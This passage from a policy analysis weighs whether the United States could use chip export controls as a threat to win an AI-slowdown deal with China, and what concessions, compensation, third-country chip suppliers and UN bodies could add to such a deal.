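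The leader's 80 holds only if the follower cannot use the freeze to catch up in secret. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, describes how fear of secret catch-up leads supporters of a slower pace to favour tight controls. If the technology is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

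China has a historical reason to be wary of an AI deal with the United States. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years to develop their nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Trading throttling for pacing

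Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose to make the race less attractive to China. They start from the claim that it will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling". The argument has four steps, of which the middle two are implied by the conclusion:

1. China will reject a slower pace if that means staying second for good.
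2. It will keep racing as long as the race offers it more than a deal does.
3. The United States can make the race worth less to China by slowing China's AI industry, most obviously by cutting off its computing power.
4. The United States should therefore threaten to do so, and give up the threat if both countries agree to slow down.

In the example, suppose throttling cuts the follower's chance of winning from 30% to 15%. Racing is then worth −5 to the follower, so even the freeze looks better.

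Goldstein and Salib would offer restraint in using the controls as part of the bargain, whereas Amodei would keep them in place while the two countries talk.

The threat does not remove China's original objection, however. If China signs only to escape throttling, it will have reason to leave once it can make enough chips of its own. A lasting agreement would also have to give China a way out of second place, or something else it values as much.

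### Would throttling work?

China could retaliate. In the example, throttling the follower raises the leader's chance of winning to 85%, which makes the race worth 65 to the leader before any retaliation, compared with 50 without throttling. The leader will carry out its threat only if retaliation would reduce that value by less than 15, and the follower has a strong incentive to make the reduction larger.

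China's limits on rare earth exports in 2025 showed that it could do a lot of damage quickly. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it called appropriate levels. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had avoided punishing Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls for fear of upsetting the trade truce. If the United States will not use controls in response to cyberespionage, it may have trouble convincing China that it would use them to win a treaty.

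The United States made the threat more believable by tightening its controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. It then blacklisted the Singapore chip importer Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia. But Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export-control bureau. China may conclude from this that American companies can still weaken the controls.

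Congress could make chip export controls harder to loosen by writing them into law. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing support in both parties for tighter rules. A law would make the threat to restrict chips more credible, but it could also weaken the promise to lift the controls if China slows its AI development. If lifting them required an act of Congress, the president might be unable to keep that promise.

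Another objection is that throttling would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive to do without foreign technology. In its December analysis, the firm estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use, including rented power.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
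|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce a larger gap in every column. But if the controls themselves turned slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. The United States would have given up the revenue for a larger lead in 2027 that did not last. Throttling is therefore more useful for getting an agreement within a year or two than for holding China back indefinitely.

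Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because shifting influence in the White House and fear of retaliation will keep the United States from committing to either. That could be worse for Goldstein and Salib's plan than a clear choice, because it would give China a reason to build its own chips without pressuring it enough to make a deal.

### What could be offered instead

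The most obvious concession the United States could offer is access to chips, since Beijing wants relief from technology restrictions. But China has shown little eagerness for the chips on offer. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy, and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) had argued a year earlier that China did not want them. China would presumably value newer chips more, but the United States is least willing to sell those.

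The United States has also been trading access to its chips for things other than limits on AI. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Each chip sold this way leaves the United States with less to offer China in return for limits on AI.

Rented computing power would be a better thing for the United States to offer China than chips. China could keep chips after breaking an agreement, but a cloud company could cut off its access the same day. China might refuse to depend on rented computing for that reason. The two governments could reduce this risk by putting the computers in a third country and requiring both governments to agree before anyone cuts off access.

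The United States and China could also share the benefits of AI, such as new medicines or tools for defending computer networks. Sharing finished products would reveal less than sharing the models that produced them. But it would do little for a government whose main worry is military, and some defensive tools would also help attackers find weaknesses.

Security assurances address that worry more directly. For example, the two countries could promise not to use AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Such promises are easy to make and to break, as Russia showed by breaking its 1994 promise to Ukraine. China might instead ask for concessions over Taiwan, but the United States could hardly grant them without endangering the source of most leading AI chips.

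### The incremental cost of slowing down

The ozone fund could work out what to pay because a refrigerator factory's extra costs were mostly on its invoices. The commercial cost of slower AI development is harder to calculate. If a company expects a new model to earn $20 billion a year, a treaty that makes it wait 90 days postpones about $5 billion of revenue. The company will keep most of its customers if all its competitors wait too, but it may permanently lose them to any that don't. The incremental cost therefore depends on who else has joined, and it is lowest when everyone has.

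Money is a poor way to compensate a country for lost military advantage. A government judges its armed forces against a rival's, so if both countries slow down equally, neither has necessarily lost anything that needs compensation. If one gives up more, it may spend the compensation on other weapons. Governments would also have to reveal military plans to prove their losses, and they would have an incentive to exaggerate. It would make more sense to adjust the limits themselves, for instance by asking the country that is ahead to slow down first or by more.

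The ozone fund's method would suit countries outside the race better. Giving 50 countries 1,000 H100s each would cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, before buildings and electricity. That is a small sum for the governments and companies leading the race, though inspectors would have to watch clusters of that size. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a related approach for export controls, offering better terms to partners such as India and Poland and using chips as leverage.

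### The other chip suppliers

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each weaken an agreement by continuing to supply a country that the others were trying to restrict. They have much less say in the talks than their place in the supply chain would suggest, partly because the United States can apply its own export law to their companies.

| | What it supplies | What it stands to lose |
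|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | ASML's sales to China |
| Taiwan | Almost every leading AI chip | Export income, and a reason for others to defend it |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Memory sales, and its companies' factories in China |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and light-sensitive chemicals | Sales to Chinese factories, and rare earths from China |

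South Korea may have the quickest leverage, because Huawei needs memory for every chip it makes, while a lithography machine keeps working for years after delivery. Taiwan has the most to fear from an agreement between the United States and China. It could lose business if they capped chip production, and it would have no part in the negotiations. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) names Taiwan as the first of America's partners that a break-up of the chip industry would hurt.

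China can also retaliate against these smaller suppliers. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its territory, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Those chips were simple, and ASML's machines are much harder to replace. Still, before joining another confrontation, the Netherlands would want to know who would help it.

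Compensation is easier to work out for suppliers than for the two rivals, because lost sales appear in company accounts. France expected payment in the 1970s for giving up its reprocessing contract with South Korea, and the chip suppliers could reasonably ask to be paid too. They could also ask for seats on the body that decides when to cut off a customer. That would make a threatened cutoff slower to carry out but harder for one American president to abandon.

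### What the UN talks add

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian uses. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot recommend binding limits or inspect anyone, and the United States opposed the appointment of its members in February 2026.

An independent panel could still help with the bargaining by estimating how dangerous the race is. The outcome in the example of the leader and the follower depended on how much danger each saw, and neither government is likely to trust the other's estimate. Scientists provided an independent estimate for the ozone treaty when they established how much damage CFCs were doing. AI researchers disagree more than those scientists did, and the companies hold much of the evidence, including how their unreleased models behave.

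The UN also gives a voice to countries that the two powers might otherwise ignore. China has courted them by proposing a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, and Trump took much the same position in Shenzhen. For now, the UN can spread information and help poorer countries get the technology, but any limits on the most advanced models would have to start with an agreement between the United States and China.
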